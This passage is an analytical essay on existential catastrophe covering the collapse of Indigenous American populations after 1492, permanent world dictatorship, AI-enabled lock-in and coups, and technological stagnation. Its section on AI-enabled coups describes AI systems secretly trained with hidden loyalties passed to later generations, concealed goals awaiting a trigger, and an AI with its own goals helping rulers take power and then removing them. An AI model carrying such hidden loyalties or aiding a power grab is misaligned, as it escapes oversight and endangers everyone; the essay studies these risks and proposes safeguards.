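The populations that took up farming and industry grew, even when many of their members were poor or ill, but the population of the Americas collapsed after 1492. Within about fifty years of Columbus's first landing in the Caribbean, Spain had overthrown the Aztec and Inca states and brought millions of people under colonial rule. The colonists introduced cattle, wheat, Christianity and African slavery, along with smallpox, measles and other infections. This very large social change coincided with mass death, and historians still disagree about how far the two can be separated.

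### The population before 1492

No population records survive from before 1492, and Spanish officials began counting the population only after epidemics had killed many people. Early eyewitnesses had reason to exaggerate, since reports of a populous country impressed their sponsors in Europe. Tribute records are less likely to be exaggerated, but historians who use them must guess how many people lived in each household and how many paid no tribute.

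Estimates of the hemisphere's population before the conquest range from Alfred Kroeber's 8.4 million to Henry Dobyns's 112.6 million, according to *Las múltiples causas de la catástrofe* by the demographer Massimo Livi Bacci (2003). Low estimates like Kroeber's treat colonial counts as a fair guide to the population before the epidemics. Dobyns worked backwards from the number of survivors. According to *Indian Population Patterns in Colonial Spanish America*, he suggested that the population had been 20 to 25 times as large at the conquest as at its lowest point. If 4.5 million people remained at that point, the original population was 90 to 112 million. But losses differed greatly between regions, as Dobyns noted, so applying a single ratio to the whole hemisphere is risky.

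Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, tried to use all the published population estimates. They collected 119 estimates for seven regions and calculated a total for every possible combination of one estimate per region. The median total for the Americas was 60.5 million, and the middle half of the totals lay between 44.8 and 78.2 million.

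The team gave every estimate equal weight, whatever its quality. The range therefore shows how much scholars disagree, and the true figure could lie outside it. Livi Bacci prefers a lower figure, perhaps 30 or 40 million.

### The size of the loss

Koch and colleagues could not use the same method for the survivors, because they found only seven regional figures for 1600 to 1650 and none for Amazonia. Instead they took 6 million, the median of the published estimates for the hemisphere in 1600, and subtracted it from 60.5 million. This gives a loss of 54.5 million people, or 90%.

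They describe the loss as deaths, but strictly it is a fall in population. Nearly everyone alive in 1492 would have died by 1600 anyway. A population shrinks by 90% in a century when people die early and too few children are born to replace them, and subtracting the population in 1600 from the population in 1492 doesn't show how much of the fall came from each.

In The World's *European colonization of the Americas killed 10 percent of world population* (2019), the researchers put the loss at about a tenth of humanity. That implies some 490 million people outside the Americas. With the same number for the rest of the world, other estimates give very different shares:

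| Estimate | Population in 1492 | Loss by about 1600 | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ángel Rosenblat | 13 million | 2.5 million (by 1570) | 0.5% |
| Livi Bacci | 30–40 million | at least 20–30 million | about 4–6% |
| Koch and colleagues | 60.5 million | 54.5 million | 10% |
| Dobyns | 112.6 million | 108 million | 18% |

Every estimate except Rosenblat's exceeds the 2008 example of ten million deaths. It is much less certain that the deaths reached the stricter threshold of a tenth of humanity. Koch and colleagues' central figure only just reaches it and Livi Bacci's falls short, though the stricter definition also includes events of "comparable impact". The researchers' claim in The World that this was the largest mortality ever relative to world population is also doubtful if the Black Death killed closer to one person in six.

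Although the deaths were confined to one hemisphere, they can count as a global catastrophe under the 2008 definition. The depopulation may also have affected the climate worldwide. Koch and colleagues calculate that forest and scrub grew back over 56 million hectares of abandoned land and took up carbon dioxide. They estimate that this regrowth accounts for about half of a 7 to 10 parts per million fall in atmospheric carbon dioxide, during a period when the world cooled by about 0.15°C.

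King, Bauska and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling ice core CO2 and land use change*, measured a different Antarctic ice core and found that the sharp dip in CO2 around 1610 in one widely used record may come from a few faulty values. Their record shows a slower fall, of 0.5 parts per million a decade from 1516 to 1670. The total fall, nearly 8 parts per million, is similar in both records, so only its suddenness is in doubt. Either way, a temperature change of 0.15°C is small compared with the loss of most of a continent's people.

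### Disease and conquest

People in the Americas had lived apart from Eurasia for about 13,000 years and kept few herd animals, the original source of many human infections, so almost nobody was immune to the new diseases. Smallpox killed an estimated 30 to 50% of Mexico's Indigenous population in 1520, and other infections followed. Koch and colleagues point out that if eight diseases each killed 30% of the people still alive, about 95% of the original population would be dead. This assumes that the population did not grow between epidemics.

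Livi Bacci (2005), in *La catastrofe non era un destino* ("The catastrophe was not a destiny"), asks why the indigenous population in much of the Americas did not recover as Europe's did after the plague. Half a dozen waves of plague struck Europe between 1348 and the early fifteenth century. Plague killed up to 80% of those it infected and left the survivors with no immunity, yet Europe lost no more than a third of its population. After each wave, the survivors had more land, married earlier and had more children.

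Failure to recover between epidemics could matter a great deal. Suppose an epidemic kills 30% of a population once in every generation. If the population recovers fully between epidemics, 70% of the original number remain after the fourth, but if births only balance ordinary deaths, 24% remain. Disease causes all the excess deaths in both cases, but the difference between them is due to whatever prevented the recovery.

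Livi Bacci blames the way Spain ruled. Colonists sent men to distant mines, separated couples for long periods, and took many young women into their own households. Of 186 Spaniards on Hispaniola (now Haiti and the Dominican Republic) who stated their wives' origin in 1514, 65 had married women from the island, and far more kept concubines and servants. Displacement also increased disease. In Peru in the 1570s, Viceroy Toledo moved scattered families into larger planned villages, where infections spread faster.

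The balance of causes varied from place to place. Livi Bacci estimates that the Taíno of Hispaniola fell from perhaps 200,000 or 300,000 people in 1492 to 12,000 in 1518, before the first recorded smallpox epidemic. But Koch and colleagues date the first outbreak of disease there to 1497. Livi Bacci thinks smallpox is unlikely to have arrived so early, because most adults who sailed from Seville were immune and the infection would have had to pass between passengers for sixty days. His argument does not rule out the earlier arrival of another infection.

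He also estimates how forced labour could have affected the food supply. Suppose that 3,000 colonists lived among 150,000 Taíno in 1502, that each colonist consumed as much as three islanders and that the islanders grew no surplus. Feeding the colonists would take about 13% of the food that the rest of the population needed. If 12,000 men also left their fields to dig for gold, and others had to feed them, the loss would rise to 36%, which the islanders could not survive for long. With ten times as many islanders, the loss would be only 3%. Livi Bacci calls the model speculative, but it shows why estimates of the population in 1492 affect explanations of its decline. The larger the population was, the less of the decline a few thousand colonists could have caused by taking labour and food, and the more must be attributed to disease.

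He attributes Peru's losses up to about 1550 mainly to war. Two heirs to the Inca throne were fighting each other before the conquistador Francisco Pizarro arrived. Afterwards, Spanish factions fought one another, using large numbers of Indigenous auxiliaries and burning the land as they went. He dates Peru's first documented epidemic to 1546, but Koch and colleagues cite reports that smallpox had already killed 30 to 50% of the Inca population in the late 1520s. If those reports are right, disease reached Peru before the conquerors did, and no Spanish policy in Peru could have caused those deaths.

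The case for disease is strongest in Mexico. *Columbus and Pandemic Contagion*, a Royal Society of Canada paper, considers disease the most plausible cause of a decline that two historical demographers put at 97%. The Indigenous population fell to a low of about 730,000 in the early 1620s, then slowly recovered. Livi Bacci accepts that new diseases were the main cause of decline in much of the Americas. Mexican farmers already produced a surplus and paid taxes, so feeding the Spaniards did less damage there than on Hispaniola.

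The Guaraní of the Jesuit missions in Paraguay are the best evidence that epidemics did not have to end in collapse. Epidemics struck the missions about every fifteen years, yet the population tripled in the century before 1730. The Jesuits protected the Guaraní from slave raiders and from forced labour for colonists, and encouraged everyone to marry early. One Jesuit, Father Cardiel, stopped smallpox from spreading by moving suspected cases to huts outside the village and confirmed cases to others further away. But the missions came long after first contact, so their success does not show that anyone could have prevented the first epidemics.

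Livi-Bacci (2006), in *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest*, finds that conquerors, officials and missionaries at the time blamed forced labour, upheaval and war as well as disease. In 1556 the viceroy of Peru warned Philip II that colonists were robbing and exhausting the Indians, who would die out like those on Hispaniola. The Crown had already issued laws to protect the Indians, but could not make the colonists obey.

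Whether the loss was preventable therefore depends on what counts as the change. Nobody in 1500 understood infection well enough to keep new diseases out of the Americas for ever, so lasting contact would have killed many people under any government. But contact did not require colonists to force people into mines, so much of the loss was avoidable if the change was contact between the hemispheres. If the change was conquest for gold and labour, the loss was much harder to separate from it, because the colonists' profits depended on the work that kept the population from recovering.

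### Existential for whom?

Humanity survived the conquest, but many societies in the Americas had ended by 1600. The Inca state and the self-governing communities of the Taíno were gone, although many people in the Caribbean today claim Taíno descent. The activist Winona LaDuke, quoted in *Endgame Philosophy*, estimates that more than 2,000 Indigenous nations have gone extinct in the western hemisphere.

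Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, propose a way of using the term "existential risk" that can cover such losses. They think it is misguided to ask whether climate change, their subject, "is an existential risk". They would use the term in its ordinary sense, a risk to the existence of some particular thing, and require the speaker to name the thing, such as humanity or global industrial society. The speaker would then ask how much a given change adds to that risk, alongside everything else that threatens the thing named.

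Some disagreements about whether the conquest of the Americas was existential disappear when each side states whom it was existential for. It was existential for the Inca state and the Taíno communities, but not for humanity or for the peoples of central Mexico, who lost most of their number and survived. None of these judgments requires an estimate of how much value the distant future holds.

The proposal has two problems. First, naming what ceased to exist does not show that its end was a loss, because some things ought to end. Abolition, for example, was existential for slavery. Second, the ordinary meaning leaves out futures in which humanity survives under permanent and terrible conditions, which Bostrom and Ord count as existential catastrophes. A reader who accepts Beard and Kemp's wording would need another name for those futures.

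It can also be hard to say when a people has ceased to exist. The Guaraní population in the missions grew, which would look like success in a census. But the Guaraní there lived under Jesuit direction, with a new religion and new marriage rules, and someone who cared about their self-government might see a serious loss.

### Living after a catastrophe

In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*, Kyle Whyte (2018) writes as a member of the Potawatomi, an Anishinaabe people of the Great Lakes. He objects to stories that treat climate change as the first apocalypse. Many hardships that other people dread, such as ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and cultural breakdown, have already happened to Indigenous peoples under colonial rule. In the nineteenth century the United States moved some Potawatomi from the Great Lakes to Kansas and Oklahoma. They had to adapt to a different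 climate and lost contact with the plants and animals of their homeland.

Whyte says some of his ancestors would have seen the present as a dystopia. He cites other Indigenous writers, including Larry Gross, who writes that "Indians survived the apocalypse", and Grace Dillon, who describes a "post-Native Apocalypse" in Indigenous literature and art.

Whyte does not object to change as such. Anishinaabe histories tell of repeated migration, and different bodies held authority in different seasons. Settlers ended that system of government, claimed the land and dismissed the authority of women. The loss he describes is largely one of "collective agency", a people's power to decide together how to live and how to change. By this standard, a change that others impose can be more disastrous than a much larger one that a society directs itself.

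Whyte's account also shows why a single label for a whole transformation can mislead. He suggests that today's settler population lives in a world its ancestors would have fantasised about. The same events produced a dystopia for Indigenous peoples, so an average of the two outcomes would describe neither group's experience. An apocalypse in Whyte's sense also doesn't have to be final. The peoples he writes about still exist, and many are working to regain control over their lands and institutions.

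### Genocide and the species-wide definition

*Endgame Philosophy* goes further than Beard and Kemp, arguing that genocide belongs within the concept of existential risk even when the concept refers to all of humanity. In 2002 Bostrom classed the annihilation of a people as a "local terminal risk" and gave the destruction of several American Indian nations as an example. He wrote that even the worst past catastrophes were, for humankind as a whole, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

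The chapter replies that people who commit genocide want to remake humanity permanently, by removing some ways of being human and imposing their own rules. That would seem to meet Bostrom's condition of a permanent limit on human potential. The philosopher Hannah Arendt similarly thought that totalitarian movements aimed to transform human nature and used the concentration camps as laboratories. The chapter adds that nothing in human nature rules out such crimes, so everyone is under threat.

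These arguments support a weaker claim than the one made in the chapter. A regime that permanently remade all of humanity would cause an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, but no genocide has achieved this so far. Destroying one people permanently removes part of what humanity could have become, but not necessarily most of it, and Bostrom's definition requires a drastic loss. The argument that genocide threatens everyone better supports calling it an existential risk factor, a condition that makes a wider catastrophe more likely.

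Genocide is also a narrower idea than the loss of a people. The 1948 Genocide Convention requires an intent to destroy a group, in whole or in part. Some colonial massacres may meet that test, but most of the depopulation described here came from disease and from colonists who wanted living workers. Beard and Kemp's wording, unlike a definition based on genocide, covers a people that ceases to exist without anyone intending it.

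The chapter also objects that no event in recorded history has met Bostrom's standard. This is true, but it is a weak objection to a concept meant for something that has not happened yet. A defender can say that the species-wide definition is meant to pick out losses that would leave nobody to recover or learn from them. The viceroy of Peru could point to Hispaniola as a warning, even if few colonists listened, whereas human extinction would leave no other country to warn.

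On this reply, a loss outside the category can still be among the worst things that have ever happened, just as a non-contagious disease can still be severe. This works as a defence of the definition, but not of Bostrom's remark about ripples, which does compare sizes and makes the destruction of whole peoples sound slight. It also does not answer everyone who uses the definition to set priorities. Someone who follows Parfit in giving enormous weight to future generations will usually rank a small reduction in the risk of extinction above the protection of one people. That ranking comes from a view about the value of future lives and has to be defended as one.

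## A permanent world dictatorship

The depopulation of the Americas killed millions of people but left humanity able to recover. A world dictatorship could make recovery impossible. According to *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, a totalitarian regime might take power with little bloodshed or economic damage, so its arrival need not be a global catastrophe under the 2008 definition. If nobody could ever remove it, Ord would still count it as an existential catastrophe. No such regime has existed, so the case for worrying about one depends on why past dictatorships ended and whether the same causes would end a global one.

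### Why totalitarian regimes ended

In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan calls a regime totalitarian if it tries to transform how its subjects think and behave. Few people change that much willingly, so such regimes rely on terror. By his count they killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. He notes that ordinary authoritarian governments, which demand less of their subjects, have proved much more durable.

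The main totalitarian regimes did not last long, and Caplan asks whether this was "inherent or accidental". If such regimes collapse by their nature, he thinks totalitarianism probably isn't a global catastrophic risk. If they fell through bad luck or avoidable mistakes, a later regime could learn from their failure and last much longer.

Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and Caplan believes he could have ruled for life with the less aggressive foreign policy his own generals favoured. In the Soviet Union and China, change came after a leader died. Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, kept the system but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. By 1985 the Soviet leadership was so old that reliable veterans of Stalin's time were hard to find, and the party chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev. His moderate reforms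 snowballed, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. After Mao's death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping returned farming largely to private hands and let most people live fairly normal lives.

Caplan argues that these systems fell because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain them. The leaders had lost faith in the system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and senior officials saw this most clearly. Caplan rejects the common Western view that the systems fell because they did not work, since Stalin and Mao were most secure while millions of their subjects starved, and reform came when conditions were better.

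A regime can protect its leaders' faith in its ideology by isolating the country, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But the country then stops learning from others and falls behind, until a rival can remove the regime at little risk. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma.

His evidence is thin, as he admits, because the collapse of the Soviet bloc is little more than a single case. A historian who blames the stagnant Soviet economy might also object that economic failure and loss of faith are hard to separate. Soviet leaders lost confidence partly because their economy compared badly with the West's.

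### How those causes could disappear

Caplan argues that three things have limited how long totalitarian regimes last: the death of leaders, loss of belief among their successors, and competition from freer countries. He thinks technology could remove the first two. Medicine that greatly extended life would postpone succession, perhaps indefinitely. Brain scans might expose secret doubters before they rose through the party, and genetic screening could keep out people inclined to think for themselves. Drugs or genetic engineering might even make the whole population docile.

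Caplan considers better surveillance less important. After Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet population afraid. The threat to the regime came from sceptics inside the party, and cameras in people's homes would not have exposed them. He also accepts that technology can work against dictators, as photocopiers and fax machines did in Eastern Europe.

World government could remove the third limit. Without freer and richer countries, officials would have nothing to compare their system with and no rival to keep up with, so the regime could stagnate safely. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*, would be nearly as stable, because each state would be as poor and oppressive as the others.

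Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He puts the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and at 25% if it falls to one.

The estimates are guesses, as he says, and they are hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter. He writes that a world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If there were even a 50% chance that this would leave only one country, the 25% estimate would imply an overall risk of at least 12.5%. His figures could still be consistent if he expects countries to remain formally independent under a world government.

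Caplan also warns that exaggerated fears of other disasters might persuade people to accept a world government, and so create the greater danger. He concedes that if humanity were really doomed without decisive action, a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil. In a 2008 blog post for the economics site Econlib, he added that readers who feared for their own future because of his chapter were taking him too seriously.

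### Lock-in through advanced AI

Even an immortal dictator could have an accident or change their mind. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) describes a form of lock-in that would not depend on any living person. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially any mental work that people can.

Human institutions change partly because each generation interprets its founders' wishes in its own way. Computers can copy information exactly, correct errors in it and store it in many places. A regime could therefore preserve a detailed record of its goals, along with a complete AI system that understood them. Whenever officials disagreed about what the founders wanted, they could start a fresh copy of the original system and ask it. Other AI systems would enforce the answer and check one another for drift from the founders' goals.

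If the regime also had overwhelming economic and military power, nobody outside it could interfere. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Their conclusion concerns what AGI would make feasible and leaves open how likely anyone is to build such an institution. The same methods could entrench a democratic constitution instead of a dictator's goals.

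Riedel has separately defined lock-in using Bostrom's idea of a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. *What is lock-in* reports that Riedel considers values locked in if an AGI singleton holds them and they do not change over time. This condition is demanding because a dictator could lock in the system's goals only by giving up the power to revise them, and could then never correct a mistake in them.

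Some writers who take the idea seriously also have doubts about it. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, called his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has also questioned the case for lock-in through AI. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that a regime would first need to dominate much of the world, then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change.

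### AI-enabled coups

In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), Bostrom suggested that one country or bloc might use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subdue the rest of the world. Caplan replied in a footnote that modern communications would make it very hard for anyone to keep a monopoly on such a breakthrough for long enough to do this. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives a reason to think he may have been wrong. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, the leading developer could use it to improve its own systems and pull further ahead of its rivals.

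The report's argument starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. They need soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these groups can refuse. AI systems that surpass top human experts, combined with capable robots, could do all this work. The report identifies three ways in which such systems could help a small group, or even one person, seize power.

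One way a dictatorship could arise is through AI systems that are loyal to a single leader. During an international crisis, for example, an army might rush to replace soldiers with robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. If nobody specified which took priority, some of the robots might follow an illegal order from the head of state. Strikes and civil disobedience would also be much less effective if machines could do the strikers' jobs.

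The second is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could order its systems to build a new generation that appeared to serve the public but secretly served them. That generation could pass the loyalty on to the next, and eventually to systems that a government bought for its armed forces. Researchers have built small demonstration models with a goal that stays hidden until a trigger appears. Detecting hidden loyalties in much more advanced systems could be very difficult.

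The third is that a few executives or officials might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, hacking and planning. They could use it, for instance, to hack into military robots or to build weapons without employing anyone who might alert the authorities. They might not need to control a whole army, since coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the remaining forces didn't intervene.

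In an interview, *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025), Davidson describes three possible routes to power. Plotters could take over an existing army or build a private force. An elected leader could also use AI to dismantle legal limits on the office, perhaps without violence.

A national coup could lead to world dictatorship if it happened in the country with the most advanced AI. Forethought suggests that this country might become so dominant that its new rulers could control the rest of the world. They could then replace even their closest allies with AI, and use AI to pursue their goals indefinitely, even after their own deaths. This would remove each of the causes that Caplan says limit totalitarian rule.

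For AI to make a permanent world dictatorship possible, developers would have to build AI much more capable than anything that existed when the report appeared, governments or companies would have to give it real power, and one group would have to gain a large lead. Rulers who depended on AI would also have to trust it. According to the report, an AI that secretly had goals of its own might help them take power and then remove them.

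According to the report, developers and governments could reduce the risk to a very low level without giving up advanced AI. It recommends that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that independent experts check them for secret loyalties, and that several companies supply military AI. It also advises governments to avoid a single centralised AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other dangers. Caplan saw the same conflict in world government, where concentrating power to prevent one disaster makes another more likely.

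### The narrow escape hatch

No regime could be absolutely certain to last forever. Greaves gives the example of a world dictatorship with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being overthrown, which she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch".

Some invented values show why she judges it by expected value. Suppose that a free future is worth 100, a future under the dictatorship is worth 2 and extinction is worth 0. For simplicity, suppose also that before the takeover everyone could count on a free future. The best possible future is still worth 100 after the takeover, because the regime might fall. But the expected value is only

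0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98

The takeover removes about 97% of what extinction would remove, enough to qualify even if the threshold is 90%. The result depends on both the chance of escape and the quality of life under the regime:

| Value of the future under the regime | Chance of escape | Expected value | Loss compared with extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 2.98 | 97% |
| 2 | 10% | 11.8 | 88% |
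| 2 | 50% | 51 | 49% |
| 60 | 1% | 60.4 | 40% |
| −100 | 1% | −98 | 198% |

With a 10% chance of escape, the takeover meets the 50% threshold but not the 90% one. If life under the regime is worth 60, the takeover meets neither threshold, even though escape is very unlikely. An unpleasant but tolerable dictatorship could therefore last almost forever without being an existential catastrophe by this measure.

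In the last row, life under the regime is as bad as life in freedom is good, so the loss is about twice that from extinction. Caplan writes that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. Even under the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, the deadliest of these regimes for its size, about three-quarters of the population survived. A death toll alone would therefore leave out most of the harm from such a regime if it never ended.

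### Secret lock-in

Greaves's second example, "Secret lock-in", concerns a dictatorship whose subjects do not know that it is permanent. Life is grim for most people, but they organise a resistance and reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. Only the dictator's inner circle knows that advanced AI has made this impossible, so people might go on hoping for as long as humanity exists.

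In Greaves's view, the existential catastrophe happens when the dictatorship takes over, not when people later learn the truth. But a definition based on evidence has difficulty with this case, because different people have different evidence. Suppose that, given what the public knows, the regime has a 50% chance of falling. With the same values as before, the expected value is 51, and the takeover narrowly misses a threshold of 50%. The inner circle knows that the regime will never fall, so for them the expected value is 2 and the takeover easily meets the threshold.

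Greaves accepts that the answer may depend on whose evidence one uses. She also considers a definition based on objective chance, which is how likely the regime is to last regardless of what anyone believes. A regime with the right technology could have almost no objective chance of falling. She leans towards the definition based on evidence because it is hard to say which science should supply the chances for something as complicated as a society. For secret lock-in, however, objective chance gives the more natural answer, because not knowing about the lock-in doesn't improve the public's prospects.

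The decisive event could even come before the takeover. In Forethought's scenario of secret loyalties, an executive might train a hidden loyalty into the crucial AI system months or years before the army used it. If nobody was likely to find that loyalty, most of the damage to humanity's prospects would already be done, even though elections continued and daily life looked normal. Anyone who waited for proof that a dictatorship was permanent would probably be too late to prevent it.

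### When people approve

Most people in Greaves's examples would be glad to escape, but people in what Ord calls a "desired dystopia" would not want to. He imagines a world locked into one fundamentalist religion, and another in which humanity deliberately replaces itself with machines that cannot feel, without realising how much less valuable they are.

If nearly everyone approves of a permanent regime, outsiders need a good reason to call it a catastrophe. Approval is normally evidence that people's lives are going well, and many people in history have ruined a society by insisting they knew better than its members. Caplan warns that nearly all totalitarian movements begin by declaring existing conditions intolerable.

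Approval of a regime is weaker evidence when the regime has produced it. Caplan suggests that a government with the right drugs or genetic technology could do without terror, because its subjects would want whatever it wanted, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Their approval would be weak evidence that they would have chosen such a life beforehand, or would still choose it if they understood the alternatives and could leave.

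Majority approval also doesn't reflect the interests of anyone the majority ignores. Free citizens may approve of a slave-owning society, for example. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* suggests that if a future society permanently mistreated animals or conscious machines, the suffering could be enormous even though most people saw nothing wrong.

The classification still depends partly on moral theory. Someone who believes that only happiness matters might value a contented but docile world at 90, while someone who thinks that freedom, truth and achievement make up most of what is valuable might value it at 5. The permanence of such a world would be an existential catastrophe at the lower value but not at the higher one.

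### How long institutions have lasted

According to *Stable totalitarianism*, every totalitarian regime so far has succumbed to outside forces, internal resistance or a drift in its values. North Korea is an exception, at least for now. Its ruling family has handed power from father to son twice, despite famine and the example of a far richer South Korea. Other kinds of institution have lasted much longer:

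| Institution | Period | Approximate duration |
|---|---|---|
| Nazi Germany | 1933–1945 | 12 years |
| Maoist China | 1949–1976 | 27 years |
| Soviet Union | 1922–1991 | 69 years |
| North Korea | since 1948 | 78 years so far |
| United States Constitution | since 1789 | 237 years so far |
| Imperial rule in China | 221 BC–AD 1912 | 2,100 years |
| Catholic Church | since the first century | nearly 2,000 years so far |

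The longest-lived institutions are easy to remember because they survived, but most national constitutions have lasted only a few decades. Long-lived institutions have also changed a great deal, and can keep their names without keeping their founders' values. China's imperial system passed through many dynasties, several of them founded by foreign conquerors. Americans have amended their constitution 27 times, including to abolish slavery. In 1864 Pope Pius IX condemned the idea that people should be free to choose their own religion, but in 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared religious freedom a right.

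In a later Econlib post on Orwell, *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, Caplan argues that later generations of dictators are usually much milder than the founders, because stable regimes attract cautious careerists, who outnumber the violent true believers after about two generations. He thinks hereditary dictators are the most likely to give up power peacefully, though North Korea's have not done so. If he is right about the general pattern, a world dictatorship might improve without a revolution, and its value would not stay at 2.

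Even a very stable regime might not last long enough to destroy most of humanity's future. A world dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling each century would last about 10,000 years on average, longer than any government in history. If humanity could otherwise survive for the billion years in Bostrom's calculation, that would be only 0.001% of its future. To have just a 1% chance of falling over the whole billion years, the regime would need a chance of falling of about one in a billion each century. If humanity would otherwise last only another 20,000 years, a much less durable dictatorship could do comparable damage.

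The same arithmetic applies to Caplan's 5% estimate, which is for a regime that lasts a thousand years or more. Such a regime would be terrible for everyone who lived under it, but a thousand years may be a tiny part of humanity's future. The chance of a truly permanent dictatorship would have to be lower than 5%.

States have existed for only about fifty centuries, which is too short a record to establish whether a failure rate of one in a billion per century is possible. The fall of past regimes also does not prove that every future one will fall, because past regimes all relied on people who grew old, changed their minds and had to train successors. If AI could do the same work without ageing or changing its goals, the main causes of past failures would no longer apply.

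But a regime with new technology could also fail in new ways, and nobody has kept a complex machine running without interruption for even a few centuries. History is therefore good reason to doubt confident predictions that a dictatorship would last forever, though it does not rule out a permanent one.

### What would make a dictatorship existential

A dictatorship could transform society without being permanent. A world government could abolish private property, close every place of worship and move half the population, then collapse after sixty years. It might kill more people than any earlier regime and would count as a global catastrophe. But survivors could still rebuild, and most of humanity's future would remain open.

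A government could give a small group permanent control of the AI systems that run the army and the economy, and at first leave homes, jobs and religions much as they were. It could even allow local elections. Few people's lives would be very different at first. But if the group later became cruel or made a serious mistake, nobody else could replace it or reverse its decisions.

Although the second government begins with the smaller social change, it is much more likely to cause an existential catastrophe because people lose the ability to correct or remove their rulers. Since the rulers might govern well, even a permanent loss of that ability is an existential catastrophe only if the future they can be expected to impose is worth a small fraction of what a free one would have been.

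## Permanent stagnation and futures that fall short

If a free and peaceful society permanently stopped developing technology, that could also meet Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe. Its people might notice nothing wrong, because their only loss would be a great improvement that never arrived. A related worry is that the improvement arrives in a form that wastes most of its value.

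### Stagnation and flawed realisation

Bostrom sorts the ways humanity could survive and still fail by whether it reaches technological maturity, the point where technology is close to the limits of what it can do. In permanent stagnation, humanity never reaches that point. Civilisation might collapse for good, go through endless cycles of collapse and recovery, or level off, which Bostrom calls plateauing.

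In a flawed realisation, humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a dismal form that nobody can later correct. One of Bostrom's examples closely resembles Ord's world of machines that cannot feel, which might build cities on other planets with nobody to enjoy them. Bostrom uses the term "subsequent ruination" for cases where a mature civilisation starts with good prospects but later loses them.

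Plateauing is the surprising entry on the list because it need not involve any suffering. Suppose that everyone on Earth lived as well as people in Denmark do now, that wars ended, and that technology then stayed the same for a billion years. With a population of one billion, this world would contain the 10^16 lives that Bostrom used to show how much extinction would destroy. But according to *Democratising Risk*, he has also estimated that a civilisation spread across our supercluster of galaxies could run some 10^38 conscious simulated beings per century. A single century of that future would contain about 10^22 times as many lives as the plateaued world's entire history. On this comparison, plateauing would be almost as great a loss as extinction, even with a billion years of comfortable life.

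### A good development that fails to happen

Greaves does not define catastrophe by technological maturity, so on her account, whether a shortfall counts as a catastrophe depends on what one could have expected beforehand. The abstract model used earlier to help classify industrialisation also covers cases where a good development fails to happen. As before, the future is worth 100 if the development happens and 10 if it does not. At even odds, the expected value is 55. If the development then fails to happen, the value drops to 10, a loss of 45. That is 82% of the loss from immediate extinction, so it counts as an existential catastrophe if the threshold is 50%.

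At odds of 1 in 20, the lower figure tried for industrialisation, the expected value beforehand was only 14.5. Failure then removes 4.5, or 31%, which is too little to count, even though people end up in exactly the same world as they do at the higher odds.

| Chance of the development | Expected value beforehand | Loss if it fails | Gain if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5 | 31% | 590% |
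| 50% | 55 | 82% | 82% |
| 95% | 95.5 | just under 90% | 5% |

With these values, failure crosses the 50% threshold if the chance of the development was above one in nine beforehand. It can never cross the 90% threshold, because a world worth 10 is always worth at least a tenth of the value expected beforehand. If the world without the development were worth only 1, failure at even odds would remove 98% of the expected value. The value of the world without the development therefore matters at least as much as the odds.

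On Greaves's account, poor prospects make a failure less catastrophic. She uses the probabilities that the evidence supports, so a society can't avoid a catastrophe just by lowering its hopes. But a society whose evidence always pointed to stagnation would lose little, in her sense, when stagnation came. This may seem odd, but people already make a similar distinction when they regard losing a house, but not failing to win a lottery, as a disaster, even if both leave a person with the same amount of money.

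When the odds of the good development are middling, raising them both reduces the risk of an existential catastrophe and increases the chance of a eucatastrophe. Greaves adds that the two outcomes may not both count as events. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is clearly an event. Never founding one has no date or place, and Greaves thinks it natural to call it a non-event. On that view, settling space could be an existential eucatastrophe even though failing to settle it would not be an existential catastrophe. An event that made settlement much less likely, such as an irrevocable ban on rockets, could still be an existential catastrophe.

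Stagnation might also happen too gradually for anyone to identify a single event as the catastrophe. Suppose the chance of the good development falls by one percentage point a year, from 50% to zero. The expected value then falls by 0.9 each year, a loss of less than 2% in the first year and about 8% in the last. No single year is a catastrophe, but over the fifty years the expected value falls from 55 to 10. One could treat the whole decline as a single long event, and Greaves's account allows this, since she does not insist on a particular definition of an event.

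### Stopping at a dangerous level of technology

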